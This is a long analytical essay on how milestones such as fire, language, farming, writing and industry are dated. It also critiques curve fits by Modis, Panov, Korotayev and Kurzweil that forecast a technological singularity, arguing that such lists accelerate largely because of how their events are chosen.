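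The date for the first control of fire depends on what counts as control. *Burn Selection* dates the earliest anatomical changes that suggest cooking to around 2 million years ago, but smaller jaws and guts are indirect evidence. Burnt bones, baked clay and reddened sediment from African sites date to between 1.4 and 1.6 million years ago, but according to *Organic geochemical evidence of human-controlled fires at Acheulean site of Valdocarros II*, many researchers doubt that people controlled those fires. The evidence for control is stronger at Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* reports further signs of burning from the luminescence of excavated bones. *Absolute chronology of the Early Palaeolithic Karatau Culture in Central Asia* cites dates of 1 million years ago for fire at the cave and 400,000 to 300,000 years ago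 for habitual use by Neanderthals in Europe.

Early humans could take fire from wildfires long before they could make it. At Barnham in England, archaeologists found traces of repeated fires together with iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck against flint. Nature Asia (2025) reports that people there were making fire more than 400,000 years ago. Before this discovery, the oldest known use of the technique was only about 50,000 years old, according to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, so one excavation made the oldest evidence about eight times older.

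### Language

Speech leaves no direct trace, and comparing living languages becomes unreliable beyond about 10,000 years, because words and grammar change too much. Instead, researchers rely on anatomy, tools, symbolic objects and the splits between human populations. Each of these proxies dates something that a speaker might have needed or produced, rather than language itself.

The anatomical evidence includes the hyoid, a small bone in the throat that anchors the tongue. A hyoid about 3.3 million years old from an australopithecine, an early human relative, resembles an ape's. Hyoids from Spain that are more than 400,000 years old, and one from a Neanderthal who lived about 60,000 years ago, look much more like ours. If Neanderthals and modern humans inherited this trait from the same population, that population could probably make many speech sounds more than 500,000 years ago. However,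 a modern hyoid is compatible with language but does not demonstrate grammar, because making sounds is a small part of language. Parrots imitate speech without a human throat, and deaf people use full languages without any sound.

The first stone tools are about 3 million years old, but they are weak evidence that language is equally old. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* rejects the idea that these tools reflect a leap in intelligence, because making them required little more than striking two suitable stones together. The technology hardly changed for well over a million years, and orangutans can produce similar tools if they have the right materials. Later handaxes required more planning, but a learner can pick up much of the skill by watching.

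Symbolic objects give much younger dates. Shell beads from Africa and the Middle East are more than 100,000 years old, and people at Blombos Cave in South Africa engraved patterns on pieces of ochre about 75,000 years ago. Modis's 2026 list dates the earliest burial to 100,000 years ago and the earliest rock art to 40,000. People who wore beads and buried their dead probably talked about what these things meant, so the objects suggest a latest date for the start of language. They cannot suggest an earliest date, because wood, feathers and body paint rarely survive and speech leaves no remains. The first Australians certainly had language, yet their earliest sites contain few symbolic objects. The wealth of art and ornaments after about 50,000 years ago shows when symbols became common, not when people were first able to use them, so some writers are mistaken to treat it as the beginning of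 language.

Any healthy child can learn any human language, whatever the child's ancestry, so the capacity for language probably predates the earliest population split among living people, between the ancestors of some southern African groups and those of everyone else. Genetic estimates of that split range from about 135,000 to 300,000 years ago. This is better evidence than the art because it does not depend on what survived in the ground. But the ancestral groups kept interbreeding, so a useful genetic change could have spread between them after they began to separate. The split also dates only the capacity for language, which people may have had long before they developed languages like today's.

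If Neanderthals also had language, the same reasoning dates it to more than 500,000 years ago. Whether they did is still disputed, partly because people define language differently. Someone who counts a few hundred words without grammar as language will accept an older date than someone who requires complex sentences. Words may well have come long before syntax, in which case language has no single starting date.

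Modis now dates language to 300,000 years ago, which is close to the age of the oldest fossils that many researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, but skulls of that age don't show whether their owners could talk. The date is plausible, and so are others several times younger or older. With farming dated to 11,000 years ago, the gap between language and farming is 64,000 years if language began 75,000 years ago, 289,000 if it began 300,000 years ago, and 489,000 if it began 500,000 years ago. A date of 500,000 years ago would also make language older than the earliest known fire-making.

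### First appearance, spread and dominance

Farming, writing and industry have much better records, but they have no single start date either. The date depends on whether we count a phase as beginning when the new practice first appears, when it spreads, or when most people rely on it.

Archaeologists date early farming by using radiocarbon on charred seeds and animal bones. People in the Middle East were cultivating cereals by about 11,500 years ago, and domesticated varieties, whose ripe grains stay on the stalk, became common over the next few thousand years. Farming also began independently in China, New Guinea and the Americas. It reached Britain about 6,000 years ago but Australia only with European colonists in 1788. Panov's range of 12,000 to 9,000 years ago covers farming's start in the Middle East but leaves out most of its spread. Modis dated farming to 11,000 years ago in 2003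 and to 10,070 years ago in 2026, when he also added the first cities to the entry.

The first known writing appears on clay tablets from Mesopotamia a little before 3000 BCE. Modis's two lists put it at 4,907 and 5,450 years ago, and Panov's "urban revolution" covers 6,000 to 5,000 years ago. Scribes used writing to run states and temples, but for most of the time since then nearly everyone was illiterate. The share of the world's adults who could read and write did not pass half until around the middle of the twentieth century.

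Historians can date industrialization from patents, company accounts, wage records and censuses, but they disagree about what to look for in them. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. By 1851 more than half of the people in England and Wales lived in towns. Worldwide, farming still employed roughly half of all workers around 1980. Modis put the industrial revolution at 1775 in his first list and at 1800 in his second. Panov's list, which Korotayev reprints, has one industrial revolution in 1450–1550, with workshops and printing, and another in 1830–1840, with steam and the telegraph.

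The choice can greatly change the gaps between phases. Suppose most people depended on farming by 5,000 years ago. This date is a guess, because population figures for that time are poor.

| Way of dating | Farming | Writing | Industry | Farming to writing | Writing to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance | 11,500 years ago | 5,300 years ago | 1712 | 6,200 years | 5,000 years |
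| Half of the world's people | 5,000 years ago | about 1950 | about 1980 | 4,950 years | 30 years |

The second gap is shorter than the first by a factor of only 1.2 if the phases are dated by first appearance, and by a factor of about 165 if they are dated by dominance. Either method is acceptable, but an author should use the same one throughout, and milestone lists generally mix them. Panov, for example, dates mammals to when they took over from the dinosaurs, well over 100 million years after the first mammals, but dates stone tools to their first appearance.

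### How fire and *Homo sapiens* changed places

Revised dates reversed the order of fire and *Homo sapiens* in Modis's lists. In the 2003 list, fire (325,000 years ago) came 230,000 years after *Homo sapiens* (555,000). In the 2026 list, fire (700,000) comes 400,000 years before *Homo sapiens* (300,000). Each date can be defended under some definition. For example, 555,000 years ago is near many estimates of when our ancestors separated from those of Neanderthals, and 325,000 years ago agrees with the habitual use of fire in Europe.

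The change also reverses the result of Modis's formula, in which a shorter gap after a milestone means more added complexity. In the 2003 list, the gap is 125,000 years after fire and 230,000 after *Homo sapiens*, so fire adds 1.8 times as much complexity as our species. In the 2026 list, the gap is 400,000 years after fire and 200,000 after *Homo sapiens*, so our species adds twice as much as fire. This is partly because the next milestone on the list has changed.

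Yet the overall pattern barely changes. Putting the two new dates into the 2003 list, and leaving the milestones on either side alone, gives these gaps:

| Gap | Dates of 2003 | With the two dates of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools to the earlier of the two | 1,645,000 years | 1,500,000 years |
| Between the two | 230,000 years | 400,000 years |
| The later of the two to the divergence of human DNA types | 125,000 years | 100,000 years |

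The gaps shrink at every step in both columns, even though two major events have swapped order and each date has changed by a factor of about two. A graph of the gaps would still appear to show steady acceleration, so a smooth graph gives little reassurance that the dates, or even the order of the events, are right.

### Old dates and recent judgments

On a logarithmic scale, the span from 4 billion years ago to 5 years ago is about 30 doublings, so an error of a factor of two moves a date by only about a thirtieth of the axis. By this standard, most of the ancient transitions are well dated. The ranges below are for first appearances, except those for complex cells and industry, which cover the stages that different authors choose.

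| Transition | Main evidence | Youngest date, years ago | Oldest date, years ago | Oldest ÷ youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | isotopes, molecular clocks | 3.5 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.2 |
| Complex cells | molecular clocks | 1.7 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.8 |
| Animals | fossils, fats, molecular clocks | 574 million | 800 million | 1.4 |
| Stone tools | dated layers, statistical estimates | 2.75 million | 3.9 million | 1.4 |
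| Fire | burnt remains, anatomy | 400,000 | 2 million | 5 |
| Language | anatomy, symbols, population splits | 75,000 | 500,000 or more | 7 or more |
| Farming | seeds and bones | 9,000 | 12,000 | 1.3 |
| Writing | inscriptions | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| Industry | economic records | 160 | 550 | 3.4 |

The origin of life is uncertain by some 800 million years, longer than the time since the first undisputed animal fossils, but this uncertainty would be almost invisible on a log-log plot. Even the sevenfold range of dates for language covers less than a tenth of the axis. Dating errors affect the gaps between milestones more, because each gap depends on two dates and their errors can add up. If fire were half as old as its date in the 2003 list, it would come after the next milestone.

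Recent milestones have exact dates, but it is hard to decide which events should count. Modis's 2026 list places the transistor, DNA and nuclear energy at 1949, the internet and genome sequencing at 1995, and artificial intelligence, with big data and social media, at 2023. The gaps are 46 and 28 years, so the pace appears to quicken. But the first message over ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, dates to October 1969. Using 1969 instead of 1995 makes the gaps 20 and 54 years, and the pace appears to slow. More precise dating could not settle which event to use. The choice also moves the milestone from 5 to 31 years before 2000, a factor of six, and the most recent milestones have the most influence on the end date of a fitted curve.

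## Curves fitted to milestones and the dates they give

The end date of a regular milestone series depends on the last milestone's date, the last gap and the shrink factor α. Suppose the last gap was g years and each later gap equals the previous one divided by α. The gaps still to come are then g/α, g/α², g/α³ and so on without end. Call their sum S. Multiplying every term by α gives g + g/α + g/α² + …, which is g + S. So αS = g + S, and therefore

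S = g / (α − 1)

If each gap between milestones is α times as long as the next, the singularity date t\* is the date of the last milestone plus S, the sum of all the gaps still to come. S equals the last gap if α is 2, half the last gap if α is 3, and ten times the last gap if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the gaps never shrink and the series has no end date.

### Three end dates from one list

Panov's list ends with a gap of 41 years, from 1950 to 1991. He estimated α at 2.67, so the series would end 41/1.67, or about 25, years after 1991, in about 2016. The next milestones would have come in about 2006, 2012 and 2014, and all the others within another year and a half. But Korotayev reports that Panov's own fit ended in 2004, and Korotayev's fit to the same list ends in 2027.

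| Method | What it uses | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's fit | the dates of all the milestones | 2004 |
| Last gap alone | 1950, 1991 and α = 2.67 | about 2016 |
| Korotayev's fit | the lengths of all the gaps | 2027 |

The three methods would agree if Panov's gaps shrank by a constant factor. If we take the midpoint wherever he gives a range of dates, the factor from one gap to the next varies from 0.9 to 7. For example, the gap between the use of fire and standardised stone tools is 250,000 years, but the next gap is longer, at 275,000 years. The average factor is about 2.7. Panov noticed that his value is close to the mathematical constant e (2.718) and left open whether this means anything. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which the human population also grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one revolution and the next. If more people produce more inventions, this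 population growth could explain the factor for human history, but not why the gaps between dinosaurs, mammals and apes shrank at a similar rate.

Panov's method uses the formula that Cash and colleagues applied to evolution, with four billion years as the starting distance from t\*. It fits α and t\* together to bring the whole list of milestones as close as possible to a straight line when the time left before t\* is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The old milestones largely determine α but give almost no information about t\*. Moving t\* from 2004 to 2027 adds only 23 years to the four billion left at the origin of life, but it raises the time left in 1991 from 13 years to 36.

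The dates therefore fit almost equally well. With the midpoints of Panov's ranges, this method gives the best fit for an end date of about 2007, and the time left from a typical milestone to that date then differs from the fitted line by a factor of 1.39. For an end date of 2027, the factor is 1.45. A fit to the whole list can also be poor at the recent end, which matters most for a forecast. If t\* is 2004 and α is 2.67, the milestone before the one in 1991 should have come in 1969, but Panov's list puts it in 1950.

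Korotayev worked with the gaps between milestones. After a milestone that begins a gap of g years, the time left before t\* is g + S, which equals g × α/(α − 1). For Panov's α of 2.67, the multiplier is 1.6, so the 41-year gap that began in 1950 puts t\* 66 years later, in 2016. Korotayev instead estimated the multiplier from the data and got 1.886, which puts t\* about 77 years after 1950, in 2027. That multiplier corresponds to a shrink factor of roughly 2.1, well below Panov's 2.67.

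### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length, which gives the number of milestones per year. Panov had taken the same step, while Kurzweil had plotted the time to the next event. For Modis's 2003 list, which Kurzweil also used, the best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. Korotayev's R², the share of the variation in the rates that the curve accounts for, was 0.9989. For Panov's list he found 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01, with an R² of 0.9991. Lists of shrinking gaps reach such values easily, so the high R² is weak evidence for a law.

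By this formula, each gap between milestones is about half the time left before 2029. In 1829, with 200 years left, milestones come roughly once a century. In the year 29, with 2,000 years left, they come roughly once every thousand years, and with two billion years left, roughly once every billion years.

Korotayev says he has serious doubts about how both authors chose, described and dated their milestones. He began to take the lists seriously when he found that they gave almost the same curve. He also compares their end dates with the 2026 date from von Foerster's population formula, but attributes the close match largely to coincidence.

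The two lists also agree less closely with other methods than with Korotayev's, which puts their end dates within two years of each other. Modis's gaps shrink by a factor of about 2.1 on average and the last one is 45 years, so extrapolating from the last gap alone puts the end in about 2035, some 19 years later than for Panov's list. When Panov and Modis each fitted a constant shrink factor to their own lists, Panov got 2004 and Modis got about 2022, a difference of about 18 years.

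Korotayev uses his result to correct Kurzweil, who describes the acceleration as exponential. In Modis's list, the pace after the origin of life is one milestone in two billion years, and the pace after 1950 is one in 45 years. That is a 44-million-fold increase, or about 25 doublings. If the pace had grown exponentially over those four billion years, each doubling would have taken about 160 million years, and the pace today would be almost the same as when people began to farm. But the gap after the start of farming is about 6,000 years, compared with 45 years after 1950. Only a curve whose doubling time shrinks, such as a hyperbola, can fit such a list.

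The correction is sound, and Korotayev points out that Kurzweil prints a hyperbola a few pages after the milestone graph to explain what a mathematical singularity is. Kurzweil did not notice that the two curves have the same shape, and he did not calculate his date of 2045 by fitting a curve to the list. Part of the disagreement, though, is about what goes on the horizontal axis. If each gap is half the previous one, the pace doubles with every milestone, so it grows exponentially with the number of milestones and hyperbolically with calendar time. Modis's exponential trend is exponential in the number of milestones, and it has an end date too.

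### The end date as the start of a slowdown

Taken literally, Korotayev's curve for the Modis list puts the milestones after 1995 in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029. Korotayev rejects this forecast and expects a slowdown instead. He argues by analogy with world population, which grew hyperbolically until the early 1970s and then began to depart from its curve, decades before the date at which that curve reaches infinity. He thinks the pace of milestones also began to slow some decades before 2029.

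Several others who have made such calculations also expect a slowdown. Korotayev reports that Sergey Grinchenko found an end date of 1981 in a similar series and interpreted the years since then as a period of deceleration. Panov studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth soon after calculating a date of 2004. LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, suggests that if 2000 was the turning point, change in the twenty-first century might continue at about the pace of the twentieth. Akop Nazaretyan, however, wrote that researchers had almost unanimously found the curve becoming vertical around the middle of this century. Korotayev replies that hardly anyone had calculated when the curve would become vertical, and that Panov, who had, got 2004.

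Earlier end dates have passed without incident. Korotayev credits the historian Henry Adams with the first attempt to calculate one from human history. In 1909, Adams got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

The case for an eventual slowdown is strong. LePoire reports Panov's argument that the pace cannot become infinite, because resources are limited and new technologies and cultures need time to prove themselves. But this argument doesn't establish when the slowdown will happen. The pace could level off at one milestone every 30 years or one every year, and either would be consistent with the lists up to the 1990s.

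The milestone lists don't show a slowdown that began in the 1970s. Such a slowdown should have made the gap that started in 1950 clearly longer than the fitted curves imply. In Panov's list this gap is 41 years, slightly shorter than the 43 on Korotayev's curve. In Modis's list it is 45 years, somewhat longer than the curve's 38. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown comes from population and economic growth, so it applies to milestones only if they follow the same process.

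### Modis's bell curve

Modis found a slowdown by fitting a curve that must eventually turn down. He treats the complexity added by successive milestones as a bell-shaped curve, which is the growth rate of a logistic curve:

complexity added = M·k / [(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) · (1 + e^(k(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the number of the milestone, x₀ is the position of the peak, k sets the steepness and M is the total complexity added over the whole process. Long before the peak, each milestone adds about e^k times as much complexity as the one before. The amounts level off near the peak, and long afterwards they fall by the same factor at each milestone. Under Modis's definition of complexity, the gaps between milestones lengthen as these amounts fall.

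In 2002, Modis fitted a bell curve and an exponential to his 27 complexity values. In the exponential fit, the values grow by a factor of 2.13 at each milestone, so the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor. The bell curve peaks at milestone 27.89, which Modis dates to about 1990. He reports confidence levels of 30% for the exponential and 70% for the bell curve. Each level is the probability that random errors alone would produce a fit at least as poor if the curve were correct, not the probability that the curve is correct. A level of 30% is no reason to reject the exponential.

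The most recent value favours the bell curve. For the gap that began in 1950, the exponential gives about 28 years and the bell curve about 42, while the gap in the list is 45. But Modis's data had only one entry for each milestone of the last hundred years, so he couldn't calculate an error from the spread and assigned an average one. His statistical preference for the bell curve therefore depends partly on an assumed error. It also depends on his dating the internet to 1995. If he had used 1978, the last value would lie on the exponential.

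Modis also argues that the exponential defies common sense, because it implies that all future milestones would arrive within 26 years and that people born in the 1940s could live to see all the change that will ever happen. This is a good reason to expect the exponential to fail at some point, but not to think that the peak came in 1990. The bell curve also has odd consequences. Because it is symmetrical, Modis infers that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years, about as long as he took it to have existed already.

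### Forecasts and results

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives these dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential curve, a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and infinite change would follow within a year. The 2002 article had put the next milestone on the logistic curve in 2038, apparently because it counted the 38-year gap from 2000 instead of from the last milestone in 1995.

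In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. He wrote in a later update that, under the exponential trend, milestones had been due in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had appeared. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he raised the number of missing milestones to five. He mentioned many small developments since 1995, but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

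This record counts against the exponential. The fit gave specific dates in advance, and it is hard, even judging generously, to name five developments between 2008 and 2021 that rank with the transistor. But Modis judged the result himself, without having said beforehand what would qualify. In 2012 he recalled being told to add Facebook, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison or people a thousand years from now would agree. His 2026 list includes social media in its milestone for 2023, although social media had spread widely by about 2010. If he had dated that milestone by social media, it would have fallen close to the first date in the exponential forecast.

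The logistic forecast was closer than the exponential one, but it was still ten years late. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023. That is 28 years after 1995, whereas the exponential had implied a gap of 13 years and the logistic 38.

Modis then refitted the bell curve to a new list of milestones that starts with the domestication of fire. The list draws on 128 entries, 25 of which ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. He e-mailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences, and two of them and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. The new curve peaks at milestone 13.75 of 14, and the version he published in 2026 peaks at 13.71. Both peaks fall at about 2015 if we convert them to years the same way that gives 1990 for the old peak.

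The peak has moved forward by about 25 years over about 25 years of publications. In 2002 it lay just before the internet, then the latest milestone, and it now lies between the internet and AI. Modis also fitted the same curve to a third list, 13 events chosen by Richard Coren, and it peaked at event number 12.83, in about 1860. He considered this an exceptionally good match with 1990 but said such close agreement must be fortuitous. A difference of 130 years is small on a scale of 15 billion years, but it is too large for the curve to show whether change is slowing now.

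If complexity values rise until near the end of a list and the last gaps shrink less than usual, the curve has to bend close to the end, so one would expect a peak next to the latest milestone. To show that the peak is real, Modis would need several milestones after it, with lengthening gaps between them.

### Whether the latest gaps show a slowdown

The 2026 paper reports that the shortening of the gaps has recently slowed. The dates in its list give the following gaps since the Renaissance:

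| Gap | Length in years | Previous gap ÷ this gap |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance and printing to industry | 287 | 3.2 |
| Industry to modern physics | 103 | 2.8 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 46 | 2.2 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the internet | 46 | 1.0 |
| Internet to AI | 28 | 1.6 |

The last gap is the shortest on the list, so milestones are still arriving faster than ever. But Modis is right in the limited sense that the gaps are shrinking more slowly than before. On average they shrink by a factor of 2.2 per step. At that rate, the last two gaps would have been about 21 and 9 years instead of 46 and 28. The gaps shrank less over these two steps than over any other two successive steps on the list.

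Two steps are too few to establish a trend, though. The 928-year gap between the milestone for zero and decimals and the Renaissance was shorter than the previous gap by a factor of only 1.2. Anyone looking at the list in 1500 could have concluded that acceleration was ending, but the next gap was shorter by a factor of 3.2.

The result also depends on how Modis applies his rule that each date marks when a milestone's effects began to be felt significantly in society. Yet he dates DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy to 1949, close to the discoveries, although knowledge of DNA's structure had little effect on most people's lives for decades. He dates AI, big data and social media much later in their development. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Facebook passed a billion users. If we dated this last group to 2012, the final gap would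 be 17 years and the shrink factor 2.7, which is above average.

Modis's fitted curve puts the next milestone in 2050, 27 years after AI, and later ones in about 2085 and 2142. His 2025 paper gives a range of 2050 to 2052 for the next milestone, which he expects to be a cluster that probably includes bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Modis also forecasts that AI will add more complexity than the internet, but by his formula this only means that the gap after AI will be shorter than the 28 years between the internet and AI. A gap of 27 years makes AI's contribution about 4% larger, regardless of AI's actual effects.

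If the gaps instead went back to shrinking by the average factor of 2.2, the next milestone would come in about 2036 and the series would end in about 2046. The mid-2030s will therefore be the first good time to compare the two forecasts, provided someone other than the forecaster decides in advance what counts as a milestone.

### Why the curves look alike before they bend

Modis acknowledges in the 2025 paper that all milestones before the Renaissance follow a purely exponential trend and have very little influence on the bell curve. The curve's three constants therefore depend almost entirely on the five gaps in the table.

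The mathematics of the bell curve explains why the older milestones help so little. With the steepness that Modis found in 2002, the gaps differ from those of a series with a constant shrink factor as follows:

| Milestones before the peak | How much longer the gap is under the bell curve |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 1 | 114% |
| 0 (at the peak) | 300% |

A 4% difference five milestones before the peak is far smaller than the uncertainty in most of the dates. Even a 47% difference would not stand out in lists whose shrink factors vary between about 1 and 7. The bend can show only in the last one or two gaps before the peak, which depend most on which recent events an author chooses.

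Ordinary growth curves raise the same difficulty, because a logistic curve starts out looking like an exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). The difference is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 15% at 13%, and at half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high. Modis considers a difference of 15% large enough to tell the curves apart, which may be true of accurate annual data but not of milestone lists. In his 2012 example of cumulative oil production in the United States, an exponential fits the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does. By 1951, production had reached about 20% of the estimated ceiling.

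Early growth toward a ceiling can also look hyperbolic. LePoire compares simple hyperbolic growth, in which y grows at a rate of k·y², with a version that has a ceiling at y = 1 and grows at a rate of k·[y(1 − y)]². The second grows only 2% more slowly than the first at 1% of the ceiling, and 19% more slowly at 10%. Before that, the two curves have nearly the same shape and appear to approach the same end date, although the second never becomes infinite. LePoire therefore notes that Modis's data could be either the first half of a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity.

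Over a short period, even an exponential in calendar time is hard to rule out, because a hyperbola far from t\* and a logistic curve far below its ceiling both grow at an almost constant percentage rate.

This uncertainty can make people expect a ceiling too early as well as too late. In a 2012 paper, Modis put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of the population in the United States, a level he thought the country had already reached, and at 33% outside the United States and the European Union. He did expect another wave of growth after about a decade. By 2024, about two thirds of the world's population was online.

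Modis's two curves for world population differ even more. A logistic curve fitted to data since 1950 levels off at around 9 billion people. One fitted to data from the past 2,000 years has a ceiling of 1,750 billion, which it approaches around 2700. He gives the larger ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75% either way, but even the low end of that range is almost 50 times the smaller ceiling.

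## Why almost any list of milestones seems to accelerate

Korotayev's hyperbola accounts for 99.89% of the variation in the pace of Modis's 2003 milestones, but this close fit is not strong evidence for a law of history. The curve relates two quantities from the same list of dates, and the way people make such lists ties them together. Anyone who names a few events from the last century, a few more from the last thousand years and a few from each longer stretch before that will get almost the same curve, even if history never accelerated.

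### The link between the gap and the time left

Each point on Korotayev's graph stands for one milestone. Its horizontal position is the time left before the end date t\*, and its vertical position is the pace, which is one divided by the gap to the next milestone. The next milestone also comes before t\*, so the gap is always shorter than the time left. It follows that

pace > 1 / (time left)

On a log-log plot this limit is a straight line with a slope of −1, because multiplying the time left by ten divides the limit by ten. No milestone can fall below the line, whatever happened in history. Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, 2.054 divided by the time left, runs parallel to the limit and slightly above it.

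History can only affect how far above the limit each point lies. We can measure this by dividing the time left by the gap. This ratio is 1 at the limit and could in principle be a thousand or a million. For the 26 gaps in Modis's list, with the end date at 2029, it lies between 1.3 and 3 and is typically about 2.

| Milestone | Years left before 2029 | Gap in years | Time left ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|
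| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 2.0 |
| Mammals, birds, dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 3.0 |
| Stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.3 |
| Agriculture | 11,029 | 6,093 | 1.8 |
| Steam engine | 254 | 125 | 2.0 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 79 | 45 | 1.8 |

The time left varies by a factor of more than 100 million, while the last column varies by a factor of little more than two. R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the points. On logarithmic scales the scatter is tiny next to a spread of eight powers of ten, which alone puts R² near 0.999. Even if half the values in the last column were 1.3 and the other half 3, R² would be about 0.995. Panov's values lie in a similar band, from about 1.2 to 2.6. Modis himself warns against relying on this kind of statistic when he criticises Kurzweil's graph of American output, because two straight lines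 correlate perfectly even if one is almost vertical and the other almost horizontal.

The limit explains why no points lie far below the curve, but not why none lie far above it. A point would lie far above the curve if two ancient milestones were close together, but authors tend to merge such events. For example, Modis counts the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests as a single milestone, although they were about 160 years apart. That gap is about a fifth of the 750 years that the curve gives for that time.

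A list of 27 events spaced evenly over 10 billion years would show no acceleration, and the events would form a horizontal row on the graph. But they would be 385 million years apart, so the list would leave out too much to serve as a history of the world, including everything between the first trees and the present day.

### A list from a world that never accelerates

Suppose one important event has happened every year for the last 10 billion years, and all these events matter equally. A writer wants a short list that covers the whole period but still includes recent times, so he picks about three events for each factor of ten in age, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. His list then includes events from 10, 22, 46, 100, 215, 464 and 1,000 years ago, and so on.

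Each event is then 2.15 times as old as the next one (2.15 is the cube root of 10), so the shrink factor α is 2.15. The gap after an event is its age minus the age of the next, or age × (1 − 1/α), and therefore

pace = [α / (α − 1)] / age = 1.87 / age

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, like the ones Korotayev found, even though the events in this world happen at a constant pace. The gaps shrink because the writer kept three of the 90 events between 10 and 100 years ago, but only three of the nine billion between 1 and 10 billion years ago. The number 1.87 depends on how many events he kept per factor of ten, and would be about 1.5 with two events or 2.3 with four. Modis's list has about three per factor of ten, and Korotayev's constant for it is 2.054.

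The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) derives the same result and suggests why people choose events this way. To cover a very long time and still interest today's readers, a writer needs a scale that gives more room to the present, such as powers of ten. The post adds that someone in 1600 would have named as many great events from the previous century as we would from the twentieth, but we would probably reduce the sixteenth century to the Reformation.

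Real authors don't space their events perfectly evenly, so a fairer comparison uses random dates. If 27 dates fall at random on a logarithmic scale covering nine powers of ten, R² averages about 0.97 and usually lies between 0.94 and 0.98. If one date falls at random within each third of a power of ten, R² rises to about 0.995. The lists of Modis and Panov have an even higher R², about 0.999, so their dates are more evenly spaced than random dates would be.

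This extra evenness could come from history, as a defender of the law could argue, or equally from how people chose the milestones. Someone with room for about 25 milestones will avoid naming two that are close together and will look for one to fill a long gap. Modis's lengthening time bins also favoured even spacing. R² cannot show which explanation is right.

The same habit would put the end date close to the time of writing, because with perfectly even logarithmic spacing the curve becomes infinite at the present. But authors hesitate to include very recent events. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) remarks in *2006* that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. This hesitation leaves the last gap somewhat long and can push the fitted end date a few decades into the future. For Modis's list, moving the end date from 2029 back to 2000 changes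 the fit's R² by less than 0.001.

Even so, history may really have accelerated. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* follows an earlier explanation by the same author, which attributed the acceleration of the last 2,000 years to population growth, at a rate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people. The post leaves open how much each explanation contributes, but suggests that population is probably still the main cause in historical times. That may well be right, but the evidence has to come from population figures, since a milestone list would look much the same either way.

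### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

Critics raised versions of this problem soon after Kurzweil began to publish his charts. In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether such trends could predict anything or were merely lines drawn through arbitrarily chosen points. The best-known exchange followed the publication of *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

The disputed chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, plots the time to the next event against the time before the present. In September 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart.

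His objection shows the problem with measuring time back from the present. If each gap is about half the age of the event before it, an event two weeks old should have had a successor a week ago. The line gives this absurd result whenever someone draws it, because its end date is always that day. A curve with a fitted end date avoids this problem, so it gives a fairer test. Modis's exponential curve failed such a test when its predicted milestones did not appear on time.

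Kurzweil answered Drum by email that a log-log plot shows only past acceleration and should not be extended, since a logarithmic time axis cannot reach into the future. He is right about the axis, but Drum had extended the line only from about 1975 to 2005, and a logarithmic axis can show those years. If the line described a real regularity, it should have held for them too. Kurzweil's answer also implies that the chart cannot be used to forecast anything.

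Kurzweil preferred to extend charts with ordinary calendar time on the horizontal axis, and he pointed to one showing how long communication technologies took to reach mass use, from the telephone to the mobile phone. This is better evidence than a list of milestones, because a researcher can measure adoption by the same rule for each technology. But in 2005, the chart could include a technology from 1876 that had taken up to 129 years to reach mass use, while one from 1990 could appear only if it had taken 15 years or less. Recent technologies that spread slowly were missing because they had not yet reached mass use, so adoption times on such a chart tend to fall even if adoption has not sped up.

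The writer Kevin Kelly took Drum's point further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that a graph drawn when cities appeared or when radio was invented would have put it at that time too. He called the singularity a mirage that travels along with us, because an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it.

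Kelly is right about exponential curves and about any chart that measures time back from the day it was drawn, but he is wrong if he means that a fixed list always gives an end date close to its last entry. If we cut Modis's list off at the industrial revolution, in 1775, the best-fitting hyperbola ends in about 2080, some three centuries later. A hyperbola has a definite end date, so someone living long before that date can tell that it is far off.

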